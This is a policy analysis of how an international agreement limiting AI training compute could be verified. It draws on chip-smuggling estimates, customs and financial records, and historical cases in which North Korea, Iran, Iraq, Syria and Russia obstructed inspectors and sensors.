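Smuggling accounts for part of the remainder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The low end of the interval would be enough for about nine training runs of 32,000 H100-equivalents each, and the high end enough for fifty.

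Epoch combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by each dealer's estimated sales, and gives 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but both rely on guesses. For the first, Epoch assumed that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considered anything from 10% to 80% possible.

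Other estimates overlap with Epoch's. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. CNAS (2025), a report by an American think tank, describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for banned chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the think tank calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

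Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is one of the larger cases of chip accounting for a single company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also be in storage or recorded incorrectly. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

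#### Customs records

Customs records can reveal a gap between what one country says it sent and what another says it received. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. One of the two sets of figures came from China's customs service, and a government under investigation could tell its customs service to stop publishing such data.

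The records also contain many unintentional errors. The United States reported importing $40 billion of chips in 2023, or 3% of world imports. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates from the country's chip use that it must have imported about 15% of world production. Such gaps probably arise in part because many chips cross the border inside finished products. An accurate figure that looks suspicious can also have an innocent explanation. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* says this could mean that Malaysia was building data centers or that smugglers were using it as a route to China.

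#### Chips that China makes

Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes and uses at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Epoch expects it to produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

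Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. A count based on Nvidia's sales would miss Huawei's chips.

Factory records may not be enough to find undeclared data centers either. TSMC has made more than three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of US rules, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP. Huawei also stockpiled dies and memory before export controls took effect, so it can produce more finished chips in a year than that year's deliveries from its suppliers would allow.

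Estimates of China's total compute are correspondingly uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans three million, nearly a hundred times the 32,000 chips that a verifier might be looking for.

### Money and informants

Financial intelligence looks for large or unusual payments. Epoch puts the capital cost of a large AI data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for its computers. At that rate, the hidden 15 MW site would cost about $440 million, including about $300 million for computers and networking. Banks in many countries already have to report suspicious payments. Wasil and colleagues describe an American case in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100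 million.

Tracking payments works best when the buyer has to pay foreigners through foreign banks. If a government pays its own chip maker from its treasury, foreign banks may have nothing to report. Even when payments do pass through foreign banks, ownership may be hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, traced diverted chips through trade and ownership records. It found that Megaspeed's complicated ownership may have ties to China, and said that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

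An informant can tell the verifier where a building is and what is inside it. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over the misuse of customers' money, and the three people who exposed it received $83 million. American law protected them, but an engineer who reports a secret government data center may be charged with treason. The engineer would need a safe way to make contact and probably a way out of the country.

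Informants can also be wrong, or work for the government they claim to expose. A verifier would want to check a tip against satellite images before accusing anyone. Small sites are again the hardest to find, because fewer people work there who could report them.

### Training across several sites

A state could split 32,000 chips evenly among ten sites instead of housing them at one. At 1.5 kW per chip, each site's 3,200 chips would need 4.8 MW, less than half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Harack and colleagues assume that such splitting will be practical, and therefore conclude that verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

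Splitting the run across ten small sites also gives the verifier more chances to find it. Suppose the verifier has a 90% chance of finding a single large site but only a 10% chance of finding each small one. If the chances for the small sites are independent, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, so splitting the run lowers the chance of discovery only from 90% to 65%. The state also needs ten groups of staff and connections between the sites, any of which could reveal the run.

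Finding one small site, however, proves much less. A building with 3,200 chips would need at least two years to complete the run on its own, and its owner could call it an unregistered commercial data center. The verifier might never learn of the other nine sites. Chip accounting avoids this weakness because the total shortfall is 32,000 chips whether they are in one building or ten, but a shortfall of that size is hard to notice when the count is uncertain by several hundred thousand.

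### Inspectors need an address too

Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA compare satellite images with what a state has told them, and use the images to plan their visits. AI inspectors would need this help even more, since China alone had 633 hyperscale and large data centers in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Most of the computers in these centers may have nothing to do with advanced AI, but the buildings could look much the same from above.

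If a screening program wrongly flagged 5% of these buildings, it would give inspectors 32 false leads and, at best, the hidden site as well. A small inspectorate could reasonably visit 33 buildings, but visiting all 633 would take years. To confirm or rule out the leads, though, inspectors would need the right to demand visits to sites the state hasn't declared.

Some hidden chips might be in places inspectors already visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, in secret rooms at declared data centers, and in warehouses that secretly run the chips they are supposed to store. It suggests checks of a building's design and "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors search for things the host says aren't there. Satellites could spot an undeclared extension, but someone would have to go inside to find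 an extra row of servers behind an existing wall.

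## How states have obstructed inspectors, cameras and sensors

Several governments have had to decide whether to let foreigners inspect their reactors, missile plants and chemical storage sites. No government has yet faced that decision about a data center, so these earlier cases are the best available evidence on whether people or devices are easier to shut out.

Inspectors in these disputes risk losing continuity of knowledge. Suppose inspectors from the IAEA count the used fuel rods in a storage pond, seal the cover and aim a camera at it. When they return, they check that the seals are whole and that the recording has no gaps. If so, the old count still holds, and nobody has to measure thousands of radioactive rods again. Otherwise they have to recount, and the recount shows only what is there now. That may be enough to reveal missing rods, but it helps much less with a workshop that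 makes machine parts, because nobody can count the parts that left while the camera was off.

### North Korea

In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. The IAEA monitored the freeze with seals, fifteen cameras that ran day and night, and inspectors who worked in pairs and could make surprise visits within an hour. In October 2002, the US government said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, and the deal fell apart. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives the sequence:

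- **12 December:** North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would act alone if the agency was slow.
- **21 December:** It cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled the surveillance equipment there.
- **22 December:** It did the same at the pond, which held more than 8,000 used fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium.
- **23 and 24 December:** It cut seals at the fuel plant, then seals and cameras at the reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.
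- **27 December:** It told the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to go on 31 December.

North Korea disabled the monitoring devices first, and the inspectors stayed for a week after the last one was disabled. IAEA headquarters also learned from them what was happening. According to an IAEA account of their departure, the inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors then took home the cut seals and all the tapes and video cards from the fifteen cameras. Without the inspectors, the agency might have lost the recordings as well as the cameras.

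North Korea claimed that the freeze was a matter between it and Washington and had nothing to do with its IAEA safeguards agreement. The agency disagreed. It offered to discuss which cameras could be removed and sent a list of the equipment that had to stay, which North Korea ignored.

Inspectors returned to North Korea in July 2007 under a new deal. By then the country had tested a nuclear weapon, and seals on a closed plant couldn't show how much plutonium it had produced in the four and a half years without monitoring. In September 2008, North Korea had the seals and cameras removed from only the reprocessing plant and said inspectors would have no further access to it, according to the IAEA (2008). It reversed that decision in October, after the United States took it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

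On 14 April 2009, North Korea told IAEA inspectors that it was ending all cooperation. The IAEA (2009) reported that the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras on 15 April and left on the 16th. Inspectors have not returned since.

#### What the IAEA can still see

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA normally compares a state's declarations with data collected by its inspectors and with outside sources such as satellite images, trade data and news reports. In North Korea, the agency has had to rely almost entirely on outside sources since 2009.

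The IAEA has learned a surprising amount about North Korea's nuclear program from satellite images. Its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes a strong flow of water from the cooling system of a new reactor in late 2023. During a cold spell that December, analysts saw steam and melting ice in the river. The water had to be warm, which meant the reactor had started up. At the older reactor, they noted eleven shutdowns of a few days each and one of up to 26 days. They also dated the construction of an annex at Kangson, a suspected enrichment site near Pyongyang, to within a few weeks.

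But the IAEA says that without access it can't confirm whether these facilities are operating, how they are laid out inside, or what they are for. A building full of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, is harder to detect from a distance than a reactor, which has to get rid of a great deal of heat. In August 2026, the agency identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon as an enrichment plant with room for up to 28 groups of centrifuges. It compared satellite images taken during construction with photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reports. North Korean state media had published the photographs, which a government trying to hide the building could have withheld.

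### Iran's sealed recordings

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional measures. But Iran and the IAEA agreed that the cameras and meters would keep running and that the agency would service them every three months. The recordings would stay in Iran under seal, so that the agency could reconstruct what it had missed if Iran returned to the deal.

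For more than fifteen months, the cameras were in place and mostly working, but the IAEA couldn't watch what they recorded. Cankaya's design for data centers has a similar weakness, because the operator keeps the copied traffic and could refuse to hand it over.

The arrangement also failed to protect the recordings. In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data. Iran didn't let the IAEA install replacement cameras until December, and the agency couldn't rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime. Crisis Group quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi as telling the agency's board that Iran's failure to answer requests for access to the equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge.

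On 8 June 2022, Iran announced that it would remove the extra monitoring equipment, including 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) estimated that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back within three to four weeks and the old recordings stayed sealed. This was presumably because a workshop can make only a limited number of parts in a few weeks, so the agency could have put an upper limit on how many were made while the cameras were gone.

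In May 2025, the IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It added that restoring this knowledge would not be possible.

The removal did not include about forty cameras covered by Iran's basic safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Inspectors also kept visiting the declared enrichment plants until June 2025, three years after the extra cameras came down. But Iran had stopped allowing more intrusive visits, which can include places it hasn't declared as nuclear facilities, in February 2021. Iran cut both the devices and the visits that it regarded as optional, and for a time kept those it accepted as obligatory.

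#### After the airstrikes

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections might resume, but Iran said in November that the agreement was over. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped work.

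The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) shows how much knowledge of Iran's uranium the agency lost as a result. Just before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and its inspectors had verified 98% of it. By June 2026, the agency could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of any of Iran's enriched uranium.

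In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked for access, but Iran refused. The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants is. It cancelled a visit planned for June 2025 because of the attacks. Iran says the plant was also attacked, which the IAEA can't verify either.

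Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks on Iran for the disruption to inspections, saying in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. His argument is reasonable for June 2025, when the agency withdrew because of the bombing, but weaker for the period since. Thirteen declared facilities escaped the 2025 attacks, yet IAEA inspectors entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the three months before the agency's June 2026 report.

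Little had changed by late November. The IAEA had asked Iran on 13 November to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, that Bushehr was again the only place the agency had inspected that quarter.

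### Iraq: cameras in the dark

Iraq had far less choice about inspections. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place until it did. A special commission, UNSCOM, carried out the inspections with the IAEA.

The Iraqi government obstructed UN inspectors from the start. In June 1991, soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment. That September, Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days for refusing to give up documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Both attempts failed, and the photographs and documents helped expose a programme that Iraq had denied having.

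In 1993, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM install cameras at two rocket test sites. Under a compromise in July, UNSCOM could install them but not turn them on, and it took about two more months to get them running. UNSCOM later built a network of cameras and other sensors across the country, which its staff in Baghdad maintained.

In the autumn of 1997, Iraq ordered the American inspectors out, and UNSCOM's visits stopped for about three weeks. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, told the Security Council that Iraq had moved equipment out of view of the cameras during that time. Someone also appeared to have covered lenses and turned off the lights in some of the buildings. Darkness can defeat a camera that still works, but inspectors in the country could have visited the buildings to check.

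In August 1998, Iraq stopped UNSCOM's searches for hidden weapons but let it go on monitoring known sites through cameras and staff visits. At the end of October, Iraq stopped cooperating with the monitoring too. It soon backed down under threat of bombing, but inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British airstrikes, and stayed away for almost four years.

Iraq found it much harder to stop surveillance from the air. In November 1997 it threatened to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane that flew missions for UNSCOM, but the flights continued. Photographs from that height couldn't replace a search of a laboratory, though. Investigators put together a fairly complete account of Iraq's weapons only after the American-led invasion of 2003, when they could go wherever they liked, and they found that Iraq had no stockpiles left.

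### Syria: an inspection by camera

Syria is the best example of a remote method replacing a visit. Under threat of American airstrikes, it joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 and declared 23 sites. Inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the ban, visited 21 of them within about a month. The civil war made the other two too dangerous to reach.

For one of these, near Aleppo, the OPCW gave Syrian personnel sealed cameras and told them what to film. The inspectors then authenticated the location and time of the footage. The footage showed an abandoned building with heavy battle damage, as Syria had declared.

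The method suited that job well because Syria wanted the inspectors to accept its declaration, the question was simple, and a ruined building is hard to fake. The method resembles the video walkthroughs that some researchers propose for checking exported AI chips, but it would be much easier to deceive inspectors with footage of a server rack. The cameras could also film only sites that Syria had disclosed to the OPCW.

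Syria also obstructed the OPCW in less visible ways. It missed the early deadlines for shipping out its declared chemicals, citing the fighting, and the last of about 1,300 tonnes left in June 2014. OPCW experts then spent years asking about gaps in its declaration, which Syria repeatedly amended. From 2021, Syria refused a visa to one of the experts, which delayed the next round of talks for well over a year. After a suspected chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, inspectors took two weeks to reach the site, partly because someone had shot at a UN security team that went ahead of them.

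Each delay had an explanation, and the war made several of the explanations plausible. But investigators found that Syrian forces had used sarin in 2017, three years after the government had supposedly given up its whole stockpile. The OPCW began to get much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited its experts in, though some of the evidence will have disappeared by now. The OPCW said more than a hundred sites might need checking.

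### Russian stations that stopped sending data

On 8 August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile test range on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists. Two days later, two Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data, and two more stopped on 13 August. All four sample the air for radioactive particles, so their data might have helped outsiders work out what had exploded.

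The operators of the first two stations reported communication and network problems, which could have been true but would have been quite a coincidence. The Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, argued instead that sending the data was voluntary. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so the network still operates provisionally. By 20 August, the network's head, Lassina Zerbo, had reported that two of the stations were working again and sending the withheld data.

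Three of the network's seismic stations and one of its stations for detecting very low-pitched sound recorded the explosion. In the following days, an air filter in northern Norway, near the Russian border, collected a tiny amount of radioactive iodine, though the Norwegian authorities couldn't establish whether it came from Nyonoksa. Russia's weather service then published a list of short-lived radioactive substances it had detected nearby, which pointed to a nuclear reactor. The US government later said the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

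Outsiders learned roughly what had happened despite the silence, because sound and radioactive particles cross borders and a large network of sensors was already running on the day of the explosion.

### Two missile treaties

Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of movements and other changes in between. Each monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

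Under the New START treaty, inspections stopped before data exchanges did. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared its bases temporarily off limits. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions made it hard for Russian inspectors to reach the United States. The two countries kept exchanging data and notifications until Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, almost three years after the last inspection. The United States then began to withhold its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired in February 2026.

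Neither the United States nor Russia could switch off the other's satellites. Each could use them to count silos, submarines and bombers, so American officials could rule out a large Russian build-up. But satellites can't show how many warheads are on a particular missile, because the nose cone hides them. Inspectors used to check that number. In its report on 2024, the US State Department thought that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Inspectors might have reduced that uncertainty if Russia had still been admitting them.

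The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of medium-range missiles, has the best record of long-term access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that while American inspectors were at Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors watched the gate of the Hercules factory in Utah. Both groups stayed for thirteen years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, until their task under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001.

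In one dispute, in March 1990, Soviet officials let several missiles leave Votkinsk without allowing the Americans to X-ray them. The Americans knew immediately because they were standing at the gate, and the two governments settled the matter within weeks. Each government also had a reason not to expel the other's inspectors, because it would have lost its own place, in Votkinsk for the Americans and in Utah for the Soviets.

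Conditions were unusually favourable because relations were improving, both governments wanted to get rid of the missiles, and a missile is a large object that has to leave a factory by road or rail. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. American intelligence had detected the missile's tests years after the inspections ended. Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate probably wouldn't have seen it anyway, since another company developed it.

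### Did devices last longer than visits?

| Case | What stopped, and in what order | What outsiders could still observe | Did they recover what they missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002 | Seals and cameras, then inspectors a week later | Construction and signs of operation | Only partly, after inspectors returned in 2007 |
| North Korea, 2009 | Seals, cameras and inspectors, all within two days | The same | No, inspectors have not returned |
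| Iran, 2021–2022 | Access to recordings and the more intrusive visits, then 27 cameras | Ordinary inspections and about 40 cameras continued | No, not for centrifuge parts |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Nearly all inspections, during and after airstrikes | Damage to buildings and vehicle traffic | Not by late November 2026 |
| Iraq, 1997–1998 | Visits, while someone obscured cameras; later searches, then monitoring | Photographs from aircraft and satellites | Largely, after the 2003 invasion |
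| Syria, from 2013 | Visas and access, with repeated delays | Evidence from attacks and from witnesses | Partly, after the government fell |
| Russian test-ban stations, 2019 | Data from four stations, two to five days after the blast | Seismic signals, sound and possibly iodine | At least partly, within two weeks |
| New START, 2020–2026 | Inspections, then data almost three years later | Missiles and bombers, but not warheads | No |
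| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | Nothing for long | Not needed at the two factories | Not applicable |

The evidence from these cases is mixed on whether remote measures on a state's territory last longer than visits. Under New START, Russia kept sending data long after it stopped admitting inspectors. In Iraq in 1998, monitoring outlasted the searches, although it still relied on people going to the sites. North Korea in 2002 and Iran in 2022 are counterexamples.

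Whether a government obstructs verification seems to depend more on what it thinks it owes than on whether the verifier is a person or a device. North Korea tore out equipment that it said belonged to a deal with Washington. Iran removed cameras it had accepted beyond its obligations, and Russia called the data from its test-ban stations voluntary. This is a reason to make power meters and network taps binding obligations in an AI agreement rather than leave them to a side arrangement. The protection is modest, because North Korea ignored a safeguards agreement that was binding.

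Inspection visits and on-site devices both depended on the state's consent, and in North Korea and Iran the verifier eventually lost nearly all of both. Satellites and foreign sensors kept working in every case, but they usually provided less useful information. They could show that a reactor was warm or that trucks were using a tunnel, but not how much plutonium or uranium was inside.

This is a small sample, and I would be wary of any percentage calculated from it. →

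## What a refusal or a silent sensor tells the other parties

North Korea and Iran left gaps in the record that inspectors could never fill, but neither government could hide the gaps. If an agreement treats refusal as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the verifier only has to show that the state kept inspectors out or disconnected a sensor, not that a forbidden training run took place.

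A refusal or a silent sensor works as a warning only if the state had a clear duty to admit inspectors or keep the sensor running. The verifier must also be able to rule out an accidental fault, and somebody must respond before the state has gained what it wanted.

### Why the duty has to be clear

The parties could easily disagree about whether an operator had kept a promise to "cooperate with monitoring". A better rule might require an operator to keep two meters reporting every minute, announce repairs a week ahead, and restore a lost feed within a day. The other parties could then establish fairly easily that an operator had broken the rule, but the reason would be harder to establish.

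A clear duty also makes refusals more informative. Honest states sometimes turn inspectors away too, to protect secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 sites are breaking the rules, and that cheaters refuse a visit 90% of the time and honest operators 20% of the time. Cheaters would then refuse 45 visits and honest operators 190, so only 19% of refusals would come from cheaters. If a penalty for refusing, along with better protection for secrets, cut the honest refusal rate to 1% while cheaters refused as often as before, there would be about ten honest refusals, and 83% of refusals would come from cheaters.

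### One silent sensor, then two

The same reasoning applies to a sensor that stops sending data. The following numbers are also illustrative. There is a 5% chance that a site is cheating in a given month, a cheater silences its sensor 60% of the time, and an honest operator's sensor fails 2% of the time. If the sensor goes silent, the chance of cheating is:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.049 ≈ 61%

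The top line is the chance that the site is cheating and has silenced the sensor. The bottom line adds the chance that the site is honest and the sensor has failed. One silent sensor therefore raises the chance of cheating from 5% to 61%, which is enough to justify a visit but hardly enough to justify an accusation.

Suppose the site has two sensors and both go silent. If faults at an honest site are independent, both sensors fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. If a cheater still silences both 60% of the time, the chance that the site is cheating rises to about 99%.

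But honest faults often aren't independent. Two sensors on the same power supply will both stop in a power cut, and two that share a network cable will both disappear when somebody digs it up. The second sensor then adds much less:

| Share of each sensor's honest faults that also silence the other | Chance of cheating if both go silent |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| A tenth | 93% |
| Half | 76% |
| All | 61% |

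In the last case, the second sensor adds nothing. Separate power supplies and network connections may therefore help more than a third sensor. A battery and some memory would also help, because the sensor could keep recording during a network fault and send the missing readings afterwards. The verifier could also check whether the neighbouring buildings had lost power, though a government could cut power to the whole district.

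The more reliable the sensors are, the more suspicious a silent one is. If sensors failed by accident only 0.2% of the time, a single silent one would mean a 94% chance of cheating. A state that wants to be able to blame silence on faulty equipment therefore has a reason to argue for cheap, unreliable sensors during the negotiations.

The result also depends on how suspicious the verifier was beforehand. An ally that initially put the chance of cheating at 1% would raise it to 23% after one sensor went silent, while a rival that started at 20% would raise it to 88%. They could agree on every fact about the sensor and still disagree about whether to act. This is a good reason to base the response on the broken duty, which both can observe, rather than on the probability of cheating.

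### States that want to stay in the agreement

Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography, developed by Aumann and Lindell, in which a covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to avoid discovery. The threat of discovery deters such a state when:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state would gain 100 by cheating and lose 400 if caught, any detection chance above 25% is enough to deter it. The verifier doesn't need perfect security, because it has to catch a covert adversary only once. Even a 5% chance of detection each month adds up to 46% over a year. But Cankaya cautions that a state could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only the attacks that worked reliably, so the chance of detection may be lower than the verifier thinks.

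A covert adversary would avoid silencing sensors once it knew that silence counted against it. If cheaters silenced a sensor only 5% of the time instead of 60%, one silent sensor would mean a 12% chance of cheating, because most silences would be accidental faults. Penalizing silence is still useful if the sensors are hard to fool, since cheaters have to leave them running, but if the sensors are easy to fool, it only encourages states to falsify the readings.

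The model fails for a state that is ready to leave openly. Such a state may already expect sanctions and the end of the agreement, so getting caught might add a penalty of only 20. Even if detection were certain, the state would lose 20 and gain 100. Better sensors can't change this, because they affect only the chance of detection. The other parties would have to raise the penalty or reduce the gain. A state could also cheat secretly for as long as possible, then leave the agreement when the work was nearly finished.

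### From an anomaly to a visit

A covert adversary that makes a mistake will probably blame a malfunction. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling cheating from malfunction the attribution problem. When data don't match their hash, the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that changed one digit in memory, or a bug in the checking software. The threat of detection deters much less if states can always blame a fault, but a verifier that treats every fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement with false accusations.

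The verifier can rule out some excuses by calculating how many errors to expect. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one putting the rate at up to one per billion hours of a device's operation and the other at up to thirty. A site with 40,000 chips would accumulate about 86 million chip-hours in ninety days, so even at the higher rate it should have at most about three such errors. An operator that blamed fifty mismatches on cosmic rays would not be believable. Software faults are harder to rule out because one mistake can cause thousands of mismatches, so Cankaya wants long testing beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical.

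Cankaya treats missing data, or data that don't match their hash, as an outright failure. The parties investigate if the data match but re-running the computation gives a different result, or if the computers that different parties trust give conflicting results. Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

Baker and colleagues suggest steps that could fill this gap, from mildest to most severe:

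1. The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission like those that have helped settle disputes in arms control.
2. It concentrates on the suspicious site, for example by checking more chips or a larger sample of the log.
3. The state lets the tests reveal more than a pass or a fail, and lets people examine records that only programs had examined before. The operator's own employees might go first.
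4. In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the state turn off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, or threaten to impose it with some probability, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

An agreement could attach deadlines to these steps. The operator of a silent meter might have an hour to explain and a day to repair it, after which inspectors would arrive with a replacement. If the chips also had to stop until the new meter worked, unplugging the old one would gain the operator little time. But the pause would be expensive for an honest operator. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, 40,000 idle chips would cost about $1.9 million a day. The verifier would also need another way to confirm that the chips had stopped, such as a second meter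 at the substation.

The verifier might also abuse such a procedure. Cankaya notes that equipment can leak a small piece of information by failing on purpose, because the failure is a signal. The two sides would therefore agree on how many faults to tolerate, and would be suspicious only of a higher number.

### How long a state needs

Faster warning is probably the clearest advantage of remote monitoring over periodic inspection. A verifier can know within minutes that a data feed has stopped, but learns of a refused visit only when the visit is due. If inspectors come once a quarter, a state could start a forbidden run the day after they leave, finish it, and turn them away three months later.

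Whether the earlier warning is useful depends on how quickly the state can profit. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, and assuming that one run could use all the chips equally well, 10^26 FLOP would take:

| Chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 90 |
| 40,000 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 29 |
| 200,000 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 |

If the other governments need three weeks to agree on a response, a run on 32,000 chips will be less than a quarter finished, while one on 200,000 chips will be over. A cheater could also get a head start by declaring a legal run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then unplugging the meters and continuing. With 32,000 chips, the run would pass the limit nine days later, although the model would be only slightly better than the legal one. Doubling the size of the declared run would take 81 days from when the meters were unplugged.

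Some violations don't require any training. Cankaya considers the secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a fraud or disinformation campaign, the hardest of these to detect. A state could start using its chips this way on the day it cut the feed, and might benefit within hours.

The verifier can do little more than ask questions, send inspectors and report what it knows. Other governments can impose sanctions, stop selling chips or resume work they had agreed to restrict. In the scheme that Daley describes in War on the Rocks, the parties would define a serious breach and its consequences in advance. The scheme is meant mainly to warn each side of the other's large training runs, not to stop them, so a state that openly left would still give its rival some of that warning. An agreement meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model needs a much faster response.

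### The inspection that nobody requests

Experience with chemical weapons suggests that governments may not respond at all. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, including at undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) votes to stop it. The treaty's verification annex, as reproduced by FAS, requires the organisation to tell the accused state the site at least 12 hours before inspectors are due to arrive in the country.

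By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons and 4,891 inspections of chemical plants. None was a challenge inspection, because no state had ever requested one.

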